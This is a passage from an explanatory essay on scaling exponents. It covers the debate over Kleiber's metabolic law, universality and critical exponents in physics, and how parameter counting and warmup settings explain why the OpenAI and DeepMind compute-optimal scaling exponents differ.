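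Explanations that don't involve the network can also produce an exponent of 3/4, so even knowing the exponent exactly would not show that blood vessels are responsible for it. Agutter and Wheatley review several, including one that Thomas McMahon based on bones. A column of length l and diameter d is about to buckle when l³ is proportional to d². If limbs keep to this proportion, their mass, which is proportional to l × d², grows as l⁴. Length is then proportional to M^(1/4) and diameter to M^(3/8). A muscle's power depends on its cross-section, d², and so on M^(3/4). However, basal metabolism involves little muscle work, and organisms without muscles have a metabolism too. Economos proposed combining a surface term that grows as M^(2/3) with work against gravity that grows as M.

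### Testing 2/3 against 3/4

Dodds and colleagues took the surface law's exponent of 2/3 as their null hypothesis and tested whether the published data gave any reason to reject it. They fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes and rejected an exponent if chance would produce a slope at least that far from it less than 1 percent of the time. The larger mammal collection in the table comes from Heusner (1991), and the bird collection comes from Bennett and Harvey (1987).

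| Data | Species | Fitted exponent | Compatible with 2/3? | Compatible with 3/4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber's mammals | 13 | 0.738 | No | Yes |
| Heusner's mammals up to 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 | Yes | No |
| Heusner's mammals over 10 kg | 34 | 0.877 | No | No |
| All of Heusner's mammals | 391 | 0.710 | No | No |
| Birds | 398 | 0.664 | Yes | No |

The surface law, with its exponent of 2/3, fits birds and small mammals well, but no single exponent fits all mammals. A second test, which looked for any remaining correlation between mass and the errors of the fit, did not reject 2/3 even for the full set of mammals. That test used ranks, which give less weight to the few very large species, so the result depends partly on how much those species count. In their preprint, Dodds and colleagues say they do not want to replace the 3/4 law with a 2/3 law.

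Agutter and Wheatley object to treating 2/3 as a null hypothesis because heat loss is unlikely to determine the metabolic rates of cold-blooded animals, plants and microbes, and keeping warm may not be the main use of energy even in a resting mammal. The choice of null hypothesis makes no difference for the large collections, where the data exclude one exponent or both, but it matters when there are few data. Kleiber's five species under 10 kilograms are compatible with both exponents, so a researcher would fail to reject whichever one they chose as the null.

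In 2003 White and Seymour assembled data on 619 mammal species and argued for an exponent of 2/3. Painter (2005) reports in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies* that their data give an exponent of 0.687, with a 95 percent interval of 0.674 to 0.701, which excludes both 2/3 and 3/4. Adjusting for body temperature lowers the exponent to 0.67. When Painter split the species by size, the exponent was 0.652 below 200 grams, 0.718 between 200 grams and 10 kilograms, and 0.902 above 10 kilograms. The intervals for the smallest and largest groups do not overlap.

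The group of smallest mammals contains 382 of the 619 species, and the group of largest mammals only 31, so an ordinary fit describes small mammals best. *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (2004), by a team including Savage, West and Brown, supported an exponent of 3/4. Savage and colleagues argue that an analysis should correct for the surplus of small species. There is reason to make this correction when studying how metabolism changes with size, but not when predicting the metabolic rate of a typical mammal species.

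Researchers have sometimes agreed on the numbers but disagreed about what they mean. *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate* (Hudson, Isaac and colleagues, 2013) describes an exchange from the early 1980s over 173 animals from seven mammal species. Heusner found that each species followed its own line with a slope of about 2/3. A single line drawn through all seven was steeper, because the lines of larger species lay higher, and Heusner concluded that 3/4 was a statistical artifact. Feldman and McMahon analyzed the same animals and got the same values, but concluded that 2/3 is the true exponent within a species and 3/4 the true exponent between species. The values fit both interpretations. Heusner was right that the steeper slope describes no single species, but the lines of larger species do lie higher, and that still needs an explanation.

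### Is the line curved?

An exponent that rises with body size suggests that the relation is not a power law. *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (Kolokotrones et al., 2010) argued this for mammals, adding a quadratic term to the straight line on logarithmic axes and finding a gentle upward curve. The curve would explain why studies of small mammals tend to find an exponent of 2/3 and studies with more large ones find 3/4. But the quadratic term improved the fit only slightly, raising the share of variation explained from 95.8 to 96.1 percent (Griebeler and Werner, 2016, *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling*).

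The direction of the curve matters more for the network model than its size, because the model predicts the highest local exponent in small mammals, where the data show the lowest. Clarke recounts that West and Brown reconsidered blood flow in small mammals in 2004 and 2005 and concluded that the exponent should fall below 3/4 in them, which reversed the original prediction and matched the data. The new reasoning may be correct, but the match adds little support for the theory when the same theory had earlier yielded the opposite prediction. Clarke adds that nobody has found such a curve in the basal rates of birds, reptiles or fish. These animals also have blood vessels, so a general property of blood vessels is unlikely to explain the curve in mammals. Clarke suspects that heat loss forces the smallest mammals to raise their metabolic rates, in which case the surface law would apply to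 part of the size range.

Griebeler and Werner doubt that the curve exists. They compared 16 models, some straight and some curved, on data from 519 mammal species. Some of the models corrected for body temperature, shared ancestry or both. Ancestry matters because related species are not independent evidence. The 236 rodents in the data, for example, may have similar metabolic rates simply because they inherited them. They scored the models with the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra constants. A gap of more than 10 points counts as strong evidence. The curve scored about 10 points better when they treated the species as independent, but a straight line scored 33 points better when they corrected for both ancestry and temperature. The line's slope was between 2/3 and 3/4, and the analysis ruled out both of those values.

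This is a serious challenge, but the sample was poorly suited to detecting a curve. The study left out ten orders, including those of elephants, whales, and horses and rhinoceroses, because it lacked data on temperature or ancestry. Large mammals would show most clearly whether the exponent rises with body mass.

A power law with a constant exponent can also curve on logarithmic axes if a constant is added to it, just as the irreducible loss bends a loss curve. In *What is complex allometry?*, Packard (2023) analyzed 92 measurements of Madagascan cockroaches. On logarithmic axes, a quadratic beat a straight line by 10 points on the Akaike criterion. On ordinary axes, a power law with a constant exponent fit the same measurements well, and adding a small constant accounted for the bend. Packard believes that this explains almost all reported curves on logarithmic axes. For mammals, the constant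 would have to be positive, because the line is flatter at the small end. Taken literally, a positive constant means that an animal of zero mass would have a metabolism, so the constant may describe the data without explaining them.

### Two power laws that imitate a third

The curve has a simpler possible source: metabolic rate may be the sum of two power laws. Ballesteros, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, divide an animal's energy into a part that its cells put to use, which grows in proportion to mass, and a part that it loses as heat through its surface, which grows as M^(2/3). The basal rate is then

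B = aM + bM^(2/3)

For 637 mammal species, with M in grams and B in kilojoules per hour, the best-fitting constants for the sum are a = 0.0016 and b = 0.079. Fitting a single power law to the same species gives B = 0.0692·M^0.72. The Akaike scores, where lower is better, are −1220 for the single power law, −1264 for the sum and −1271 for a quadratic. The sum fits far better than the single power law and nearly as well as the quadratic, which has one more constant.

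The local exponent of the sum is 2/3 plus one third of the first term's share of the total. It is close to 2/3 when the heat term dominates and approaches 1 as the first term's share grows. The two terms are equal at about 120 kilograms.

| Body mass | Share of the first term | Local exponent of the sum | Local exponent of the quadratic | Rate from the sum (kJ/h) | Rate from the single power law (kJ/h) |
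|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 5% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 kg | 17% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 tonne | 67% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 2,390 | 1,450 |

Neither term has an exponent of 0.72 or 3/4. The fitted value is a compromise between the two terms, and it depends on which species are in the sample. If the species lay exactly on the curve and their masses were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 10 grams to 1 tonne, a straight line through them would have a slope of 0.75. The actual collection, which has many small mammals, gives 0.72, and a collection of mice and shrews would give about 0.68. Kleiber's law could therefore appear in the data without any process that produces an exponent of 3/4. The single power law predicts well up to a few kilograms but underpredicts by 40 percent at 1 tonne.

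Ballesteros and colleagues tried to test their explanation as well as their fit. From the physics of heat loss, they estimated that b would be about 0.1 if an animal turned all its energy into heat. Compared with that, the fitted value of 0.079 implies that cells put 21 percent of the energy to use. Separately, cells capture about 42 percent of the energy in glucose and use about half of that, which also gives 21 percent. The match is less impressive than it looks, because a heat-loss estimate of 0.09 would have given 12 percent and one of 0.11 would have given 28 percent. The heat-loss estimate is proportional to the temperature difference between skin and air, which they allowed to range from 1 to 10 degrees.

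The comparison of climates is better evidence because it varies the supposed cause. Polar mammals have unusually large amounts of a protein that makes their cells release energy directly as heat, so the heat term should be relatively larger in them and their exponent should be closer to 2/3. The exponent was 0.69 for polar mammals and 0.74 for desert mammals, as expected, though there were only 14 polar species. But for flying birds the sum fits no better than a single power law, and for insects it fits worse.

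A good fit to the sum does not show that its two parts are the right ones. Painter had already proposed a different sum, based on organs. Larger mammals have proportionally smaller brains and linings of the skin and gut, while their muscle and bone stay roughly in proportion to body mass. A gram of most tissues also burns less energy in a larger animal. From dissections and tissue cultures, Painter estimated exponents of 0.57 for the first group and 0.86 for the second. Their sum fitted White and Seymour's 619 species about as well as a quadratic did. When Painter instead fitted both exponents to the metabolic data, the results were 0.56 and 0.91. Ballesteros and colleagues did the same with their 637 species and got almost exactly 2/3 and 1. Two large collections of mammals gave different pairs of exponents, and each pair agreed with the theory of the researchers who fitted it. Painter's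 first pair at least came from measurements other than the metabolic rates of whole animals, although those exponents are midpoints of rough clusters and leave out the liver and kidneys.

### Differences between kinds of animals

So far the argument has mostly been about mammals, but Kleiber's law became famous as a law for all life. The best evidence for this broader claim is the mean exponent of 146 published relations for different groups of animals and single-celled organisms. *Beyond the '3/4-power law'* (Glazier, 2005) reports a mean of 0.738, which is statistically indistinguishable from 3/4. However, only about half of the exponents lie between 0.7 and 0.8, and most come from vertebrates.

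To test whether the remaining deviations from 3/4 were measurement error, Glazier collected 642 exponents, each comparing individuals of different sizes within one of 218 animal species. Half differed significantly from 3/4. That share rose to 71 percent among studies with at least 50 measurements, whereas larger studies should have agreed more closely with 3/4 if small samples were causing the deviations. Invertebrates that live in open water also had a higher mean exponent than the others (0.947 against 0.744), perhaps because they have to keep spending energy to avoid sinking.

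The exponent varies in a similar way among individual animals in the wild. Hudson and colleagues gathered daily energy use for 1,498 birds and mammals, and every model that fitted well allowed the exponent to differ between species. Clarke argues that energy use in the field is a better test of the network model than the basal rate, since animals spend little of their lives at that rate. Clarke's estimates of the exponent differ between classes of vertebrates for both basal and field energy use.

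| Class | Exponent at rest | Exponent in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals over 150 g | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Birds | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Reptiles | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Fish | 0.83 | Not given |

Clarke nevertheless considers the network model broadly supported, outside birds and small mammals, partly because exponents seem to depend on whether animals have a circulatory system. Sponges, jellyfish and their relatives have none, and their exponents are close to 1. Animals with a circulatory system, even a simple one, mostly have exponents between 0.6 and 0.8. But jellyfish also live in open water, and Glazier's figures suggest that this may explain their high exponents instead. Corals and sea anemones, which have no circulatory system but live on the seabed, have a mean exponent of 0.73. Salps, which have a heart but drift in open water, have a mean exponent of 1.11. These are exponents within species,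 so they do not refute Clarke's comparison directly, but they show that the effects of circulation and habitat have not yet been separated.

The newest large analysis, Wang and Zhao's *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate* (2025), used 3,767 measurements from 174 cold-blooded species. The exponent was 0.768 across species and averaged 0.760 within them, both close to 3/4. But the averages for individual groups ranged from 0.722 in segmented worms to 0.816 in fish, so Wang and Zhao interpret the overall figure as an average over groups that scale differently, not as a universal constant. At the end of 2025, 3/4 remained a fair summary of many animals taken together, but biologists had not agreed on an exponent for mammals or on a mechanism.

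As with Zipf's law, deriving the accepted exponent did little to decide between mechanisms. The informative tests were those of the network model's other predictions, such as the number of capillaries, the direction in which the curve bends and the exponent in animals of realistic size. A theory of learning that derives the exponent of a loss curve also needs to be tested on its other predictions.

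## Phase transitions and universality

Critical exponents in physics are the best-understood exponents in any science. Biologists have several mechanisms that give an exponent of 3/4 and no agreed way to choose between them. Physicists also find the same exponent in systems with very different atomic details, but they have a theory that explains why those details don't affect the exponent. They can use it to predict which systems will share an exponent and to calculate its value to several decimal places.

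### A magnet and a fluid

In some crystals each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, that can point only up or down. At low temperatures neighboring spins line up and the whole crystal is magnetic. Heat disturbs the alignment, and at a critical temperature T_c the magnetization reaches zero.

Fluids have a critical point too. In a sealed vessel of water, liquid lies below vapor. As the vessel heats up, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapor denser, until the difference between them disappears at 374 °C, provided the vessel holds the right amount of water. Let t = 1 − T/T_c, the fraction by which the temperature is below the critical temperature. Close to the critical point, the magnetization of the crystal and the density difference in the fluid are both proportional to t^β, with the same exponent β ≈ 0.326.

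The simplest model of both is the Ising model, a grid of spins that each tend to match their nearest neighbors. For a fluid, an "up" spin means that a small cell of space contains a molecule, and a "down" spin means that the cell is empty. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) calculated the model's constants in three dimensions, which give β = 0.3264.

Older theories gave β = 1/2. In mean-field theory, each spin responds to the average of all the others rather than to its neighbors, and the average magnetization m satisfies m = tanh(m·T_c/T). For small x, tanh x is roughly x − x³/3, so just below the critical temperature m² is roughly 3t, where t = 1 − T/T_c, and m grows as t^(1/2). On a two-dimensional grid, the exact exponent is 1/8. At 1 percent below the critical temperature, t^β is 0.10 with the mean-field exponent, 0.22 with the three-dimensional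 one and 0.56 with the two-dimensional one.

In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted the liquid and vapor densities of eight fluids, including neon, nitrogen and methane. When he divided each temperature and density by the fluid's critical value, the points fell close to a single curve, an early and famous example of data collapse. *Law of corresponding states*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the difference between the liquid and vapor densities on this curve as about 3.5·t^(1/3) times the critical density, where t is the fractional distance below the critical temperature. At 1 percent below the critical temperature, the difference is 0.75 times the critical density, while the van der Waals equation, the mean-field theory of fluids, gives 0.40.

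The collapse alone was not enough to choose between theories. The constants that distinguish one fluid from another cancel out of the van der Waals equation when its variables are divided by their critical values, so it also predicts a collapse, but onto the wrong curve. Guggenheim's fluids had fairly similar molecules, which helps explain why they shared the coefficient 3.5 as well as the exponent. A magnet has the same exponent but a different coefficient, so it is stronger evidence that the exponent does not depend on microscopic details.

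Like Kleiber's 3/4, 1/3 is a convenient round number. As t increases by a factor of 100, t^(1/3) and t^0.326 diverge by only about 3 percent, so a theory that derived exactly 1/3 would have matched the plot despite being wrong.

### The renormalization group in one example

The renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed in 1971, replaced mean-field theory. It works by replacing small blocks of a system with single units, shrinking the result to the original spacing, and repeating. Percolation is an example short enough to work through by hand.

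Each site of a triangular lattice is filled with probability p. When p is small, the filled sites form small clusters. Above a threshold p_c, one cluster extends across the whole lattice. As p approaches p_c, the typical width of the finite clusters, called the correlation length ξ, grows as |p − p_c|^(−ν), where ν is the exponent we want to calculate.

1. Divide the lattice into triangles of three sites and replace each triangle with one new site. The new sites form another triangular lattice, with a spacing √3 times as large.
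2. Count a new site as filled if at least two of its three old sites are. All three are filled with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the new probability is p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).
3. Find the values that this step leaves unchanged, the fixed points. They are 0, 1/2 and 1. The values 0 and 1 describe an empty lattice and a full one. At 1/2 the lattice looks the same at every scale, as it should at the threshold, where clusters have no typical width.
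4. Find how quickly nearby values move away from 1/2. The slope of p' there is 3/2, so a small distance from 1/2 grows by half at each step. Starting from 0.49, p goes to 0.485, 0.478 and 0.466, and after ten steps it is below 0.08.
5. Compare the two changes. Each step divides ξ by √3, measured in lattice spacings, and multiplies the distance from the threshold by 3/2. Both can hold only if (3/2)^ν = √3, which gives ν = ln √3 / ln(3/2), or about 1.35.

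The exact value is 4/3. The 1.35 follows from the geometry of the lattice and a rule for merging sites, not from a fit to a measured curve. The rule is approximate because two filled blocks can lie side by side without their filled sites touching, and a path can run through a block that the rule counts as empty. *A real-space renormalization group for site and bond percolation* (Reynolds, Stanley and Klein, 1977) developed the method for several lattices and reported excellent agreement with known thresholds and good agreement for ν.

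The estimate of 1.35 is close to 4/3 partly by luck. On a square lattice, with blocks of four sites that count as filled when a path connects top to bottom, the same calculation gives 1.64 and a threshold of 0.618, compared with the true threshold of about 0.593. The true exponent is 4/3 on both lattices, although their thresholds differ. Changing the dimension also changes the exponent. On a one-dimensional chain, a block of three sites is connected only if all three are filled, so p' = p³. The fixed point is at 1 and the slope there is 3. Lengths also shrink by a factor of 3, so ν is exactly 1.

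### Why most details drop out

In the percolation example each step changes only one number, but in a model of a real material it changes many, such as the strength of the forces between distant neighbors. *Conformal bootstrap and the λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly* (Rychkov, 2020) describes how physicists sort these quantities. Each way of disturbing the system at its fixed point has a scaling dimension Δ. When the blocks become b times as wide, the disturbance changes by a factor of b^(d − Δ), where d is the dimension of space. Physicists call the disturbance relevant if it grows (Δ < d) and irrelevant if it shrinks (Δ > d).

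In the three-dimensional Ising model, a small departure from the critical temperature has a Δ of 1.413, so it triples each time the scale doubles. *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling* (Hasenbusch, 2025) quotes an exponent of 0.830 for the irrelevant disturbance that shrinks most slowly, which means each doubling reduces it to 0.56 times its previous strength. After ten doublings, the departure from the critical temperature is about 60,000 times as large, and the irrelevant disturbance has fallen to 0.3 percent of its original strength. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant ways therefore become almost indistinguishable at large scales, provided both start close enough to their critical temperatures to allow that many doublings. This is called universality, and materials that end at the same fixed point form a universality class.

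Usually only the dimension of space, the symmetry of the quantity that becomes ordered, and the range of the interactions still matter. In an Ising magnet, the ordered quantity is a single number, positive or negative. In superfluid helium, it behaves like an arrow free to turn in a plane, which puts helium in the XY class. *Bootstrap and Amplitudes* (2020) contrasts an exponent ν of about 0.63 at the critical point of a fluid with about 0.67 for helium. If every unit interacts equally with every other, mean-field theory becomes correct.

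| Universality class | β | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ising, two dimensions | 1/8 | 1 |
| Ising, three dimensions | 0.326 | 0.630 |
| XY, three dimensions | 0.349 | 0.672 |

Physicists can test whether a detail is irrelevant by changing it in a simulation. *Monte Carlo Study of the Phase Transition of the XY Model* (2026) reports simulations on a diamond lattice, where each site has four neighbors instead of the six on the usual cubic lattice. The simulations gave an exponent of ν = 0.671 ± 0.006, consistent with the accepted 0.6717, and curves from lattices of different sizes collapsed onto one another after rescaling. The error is small enough to exclude the Ising value of 0.630, so the collapse and the exponent together are good evidence for the XY universality class.

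### Superfluid helium in orbit

The most precise experimental test of an exponent took place on the space shuttle Columbia in 1992. Liquid helium becomes superfluid at about 2.17 kelvins, and its specific heat (the energy needed to warm it by one degree) has a narrow peak there. Near the peak, the specific heat is a constant plus a term proportional to |t|^(−α), with corrections that shrink as t approaches zero.

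Lipa, Nissen and colleagues explain in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point* why they needed to do the experiment in space. The transition temperature depends on pressure, and helium at the bottom of a vessel is under more pressure than helium at the top. This smears the transition over about 1.3 millionths of a degree for each centimeter of depth. A layer shallow enough to reduce the smearing to a billionth of a degree would be only a hundredth of a millimeter deep. But the correlation length grows so much near the transition that such a thin layer would no longer behave like bulk helium.

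The measurements in orbit ran from 22 thousandths of a degree below the transition to within 2 billionths of a degree of it. That is about seven factors of ten in t, far more than the two that the common rule of thumb requires. The fitted exponent was α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003.

The theoretical value of α differs from the measured one. The two exponents satisfy α = 2 − 3ν, so the experiment implies ν = 0.6709 ± 0.0001. Hasenbusch's simulations give ν = 0.6717, which corresponds to an α of about −0.0152. The two values of ν differ by about a tenth of a percent, but the gap in α is eight times the experiment's stated error.

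Chester, Landry and colleagues (2019) used a third method, the conformal bootstrap, in *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents*. It starts from consistency conditions that a system at its critical point should obey and excludes every set of exponents that violates them. They found ν = 0.6718 ± 0.0001, in agreement with the simulations. Adding more conditions can shrink the permitted region but cannot move it, so Rychkov considers the theoretical value settled. The disagreement with experiment would then come from an experimental error or some unrecognized physical effect. The conditions lack a full mathematical foundation, and *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) describes the corresponding proof for the three-dimensional Ising model as wide open. But the simulations do not depend on the same assumptions, so their agreement with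 the bootstrap result is hard to dismiss.

There is reason to suspect the analysis of the experiment. An earlier analysis of the same flight had given α = −0.0105 ± 0.00038. Lipa and colleagues then included measurements they had first rejected and tried to reduce systematic bias, and the exponent moved by almost six times the original error bar. Another shift of about that size would remove the conflict. However, a separate ground-based measurement of the superfluid's density gave an exponent of 0.6705 ± 0.0006, which should equal ν and is also a little low. Hasenbusch would like someone to reanalyze the orbital data or repeat the experiment.

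Hasenbusch's simulations show that an error bar can be much too small even when the fit passes the usual statistical checks. One such fit, which left out a correction term, gave 0.03863 ± 0.00005 for another exponent, η. The best estimate is 0.03816, about nine error bars away.

### Prediction without the mechanism

If a researcher measures a β of 0.326 in an unfamiliar material, the value suggests three dimensions, short-range forces and an order parameter with a single component. It does not show whether the material is a magnet or a fluid, or which short-range forces act between its atoms, because the theory that explains the exponent predicts the same value for many different mechanisms.

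A researcher who knows the dimension, the symmetry and the range of the forces can predict β without knowing anything else about the atoms. The theory of critical phenomena also explains why many different microscopic systems share an exponent, whereas linguists could not choose between the many mechanisms that produce the exponent for word frequencies. But the universality class does not determine the critical temperature, which is 647 kelvins for water and 290 for xenon. Finding out when a transition will happen still requires the microscopic details or a measurement.

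Philosophers dispute what kind of explanation this is. *Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) discusses models that look nothing like the systems they represent, such as particles hopping between the points of a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. Averages over these particles reproduce the way a liquid flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation comes from showing that the differences between the model and the liquid don't matter at large scales, rather than from the features the two share. A list of shared features would not explain why those features are necessary, why the others are irrelevant, or why such different systems share them.

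The philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015). First, if the model explains the liquid because both belong to one class, the liquid should explain the model equally well, and no scientist reasons that way. Second, belonging to the class is itself a common feature, so their account becomes the kind of common-features account they reject. Third, an explanation that appeals to a symmetry is not incomplete just because it doesn't explain the symmetry.

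*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by distinguishing a pattern across many systems from the behavior of one liquid. They want to explain the pattern, so on this reading it makes no sense to ask whether the model or the liquid has priority. This answers the first objection fairly well. The second is harder to dismiss, because ending at the same fixed point does seem to be something the systems have in common. It is an unusual common feature, though, because comparing the systems side by side doesn't reveal it. Finding it requires calculating where each system ends up, or varying the details and checking whether the exponent changes. Rice (2020), in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, points out that scientists often justify idealized models by appealing to a universality class. Whichever side is right about explanation, this justification is only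 as strong as the evidence that the real system belongs to the class.

### What a universality claim must supply

Anyone who claims universality needs to name the class and give membership conditions that a researcher can check before measuring the exponent. Otherwise, the class is only a list of systems whose exponents happen to be similar. For a magnet, the conditions are the dimension, the symmetry and the range of interaction. Claims that neural networks form universality classes need equivalent conditions.

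A claim of universality also needs more than one exponent, since a single value may have another cause, as with Zipf's law and criticality. In the three-dimensional Ising class, two scaling dimensions fix all the common exponents, so measuring two exponents lets a researcher predict the others. For helium, the superfluid density exponent ζ and the specific heat exponent α should satisfy 3ζ + α = 2. Ground-based measurements cited by Lipa and colleagues miss this by 0.0012, well within the uncertainty of 0.0027. Because the relation holds in more than one class, it tests the general theory, and identifying the class requires the exponent values themselves.

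Finally, the claim must state the range over which the exponent applies, called the scaling region. The exponent does not apply far from the critical point, where the irrelevant details still have an effect, or very close to it, where other effects interfere. For example, in a sample of xenon one millimeter high, gravity distorts the measurements once the temperature is within about one part in 10,000 of the critical value.

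One power law can also give way to another. *Bose Einstein Condensation of Magnons in BaCuSi2O6* (2026) describes a layered magnet that becomes ordered in a strong magnetic field. Its transition temperature rises as a power of the amount by which the field exceeds a critical value. At intermediate temperatures, the data fit a critical field of 23.52 teslas and an exponent of 2/3, as expected in three dimensions. At lower temperatures, the critical field is 23.17 teslas and the exponent changes to 1, as expected in two dimensions. Extrapolating the intermediate-temperature fit to absolute zero would wrongly predict that the magnet does not become ordered at 23.3 teslas.

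## Why two laboratories measured different scaling exponents

Two laboratories published values two years apart for the exponent that describes how fast a language model should grow with its training budget. The first found 0.73, and the second 0.50. Physicists who measure the same critical exponent by different methods usually agree to within a fraction of a percent. Other researchers later traced most of the gap between the two laboratories' values to how the first laboratory counted parameters and set up its training runs.

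### Two measurements of the best model size

A fixed amount of training compute, C, can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. The model size that gives the lowest loss is between these extremes. Both laboratories assumed that this best size grows as C^a. Since C is roughly 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the best number of tokens then grows as C^(1−a).

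At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Most runs used the same schedule of 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens per step. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, rose during the first 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then fell slowly to zero. For smaller compute budgets, they used the losses that models reached partway through these runs. This gave an exponent of 0.88. They then estimated how much compute each result would have needed with smaller batches of text per step, which lowered the exponent to 0.73. They concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models.

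At DeepMind, Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods.

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths, matched the learning-rate schedule to each length, and found the size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.50.
2. They fixed nine budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. Plotting loss against the logarithm of size for one budget gives a U-shaped isoFLOP curve, so named because every point on it uses the same number of operations. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. The exponent was 0.49.
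3. They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the runs and calculated the best size from it. The exponent was 0.46.

With a thousand times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies training a model 155 times as large on 6.5 times as many tokens, while an exponent of 0.50 implies increasing both model size and tokens by a factor of 32. GPT-3, whose size the first law influenced, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The first of the DeepMind methods gives an optimum of 3.7 trillion tokens for a model of that size.

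Using the wrong exponent wastes a larger share of compute as the budget grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures this waste by dividing the compute used by the compute that the best split between parameters and tokens would need to reach the same loss. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, this ratio is about 1.45 at 10^21 operations and 6.6 at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23, where the OpenAI formula recommends roughly 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens.

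### Uncounted parameters

The loss formula shows how counting can change the exponent. At the best split of a fixed compute budget C between model size N and data D, moving a little compute from size to data leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so N^α grows in proportion to D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives a best size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). With the refitted constants, the exponent is 0.366/(0.348 + 0.366), or 0.51.

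A language model first looks up each token in a table of numbers called an embedding, and ends with an output layer that gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of their parameter count N because models of different depths then fell on a single line. They also left the output layer out of their compute estimate. These omissions make little difference for a large model, but the omitted parts make up most of a small one.

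Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the DeepMind models have about N + 47,491·N^(1/3) parameters in total, where N is the OpenAI count, which leaves out the embeddings. A model with an N of one million has 5.7 million parameters in total, and one with an N of one billion has 1.05 billion. The total therefore grows only 182-fold when N grows a thousandfold.

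In the smallest models, the total parameter count grows roughly as N^(1/3), so the size-limited part of the loss falls as N^(−α/3). Replacing α with α/3 in the exponent gives 0.366/(0.116 + 0.366), or 0.76. Pearce and Song also used the DeepMind formula to simulate training runs over OpenAI's range of model sizes, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They then trained five small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

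In 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues found the same effect in two-layer networks that read 100 tokens at a time. When they counted embedding parameters, the best model size and amount of data grew with compute at nearly the same rate. When they left embeddings out, the exponents were 0.742 for size and 0.386 for data, roughly matching OpenAI's 0.73 and 0.27. The two exponents should add up to about 1, but these add up to 1.13.

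### Warmup and optimizer settings

Counting does not explain why the exponent was 0.88 before the batch adjustment. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. Using two collections of web text, they first imitated the OpenAI setup, then corrected one feature at a time.

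| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the OpenAI setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup also shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Leaving out the output layer understated the compute by about 10 percent for the largest models and 90 percent for the smallest.

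The warmup mattered because its 3,000 steps covered 1.57 billion tokens, more than the optimal number of training tokens for many small compute budgets. Small models had to train on extra tokens to finish it, which inflated the measured optimum at those budgets. The optimal number of tokens therefore appeared to grow too slowly with compute, and the optimal model size too quickly. Porian and colleagues corrected this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

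The optimizer settings also put small models at a disadvantage. With half a million tokens per step, a small model made only a few hundred updates at the compute budget that suited it best. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and one other setting separately for each model size lowered the exponent on RefinedWeb by about 0.1, from 0.602 to 0.497 with the other corrections in place and from 0.835 to 0.717 without them. OpenAI's published exponent of 0.73 is close to 0.717 because OpenAI's batch adjustment had dealt with only one of the three problems.

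Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule for the difference. A model stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so the OpenAI method underestimated what short runs could achieve. The schedule does affect the loss this way, but matching it lowered the exponent by only about 0.03 in the table, and the final setup reached 0.5 with a constant learning rate. In Pearce and Song's small models, using six decaying schedules per size instead of one raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49.

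Counting accounts for a difference of about 0.25 in the exponent in Pearce and Song's trained models, but only 0.13 to 0.17 in those of Porian and colleagues. Model size probably explains the discrepancy, since the uncounted share is larger in smaller models. All three reconciliations end close to 0.5, though Porian and colleagues had to correct the warmup and optimizer settings as well as the count.

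### The missing constant

The laboratories also disagreed about how fast the loss itself falls with compute. OpenAI reported an exponent of 0.057, or 0.050 after the batch adjustment. The DeepMind formula implies 0.155 with its original constants and 0.178 with the refitted ones. Much of this gap arises because the OpenAI formula leaves out the irreducible loss, E.

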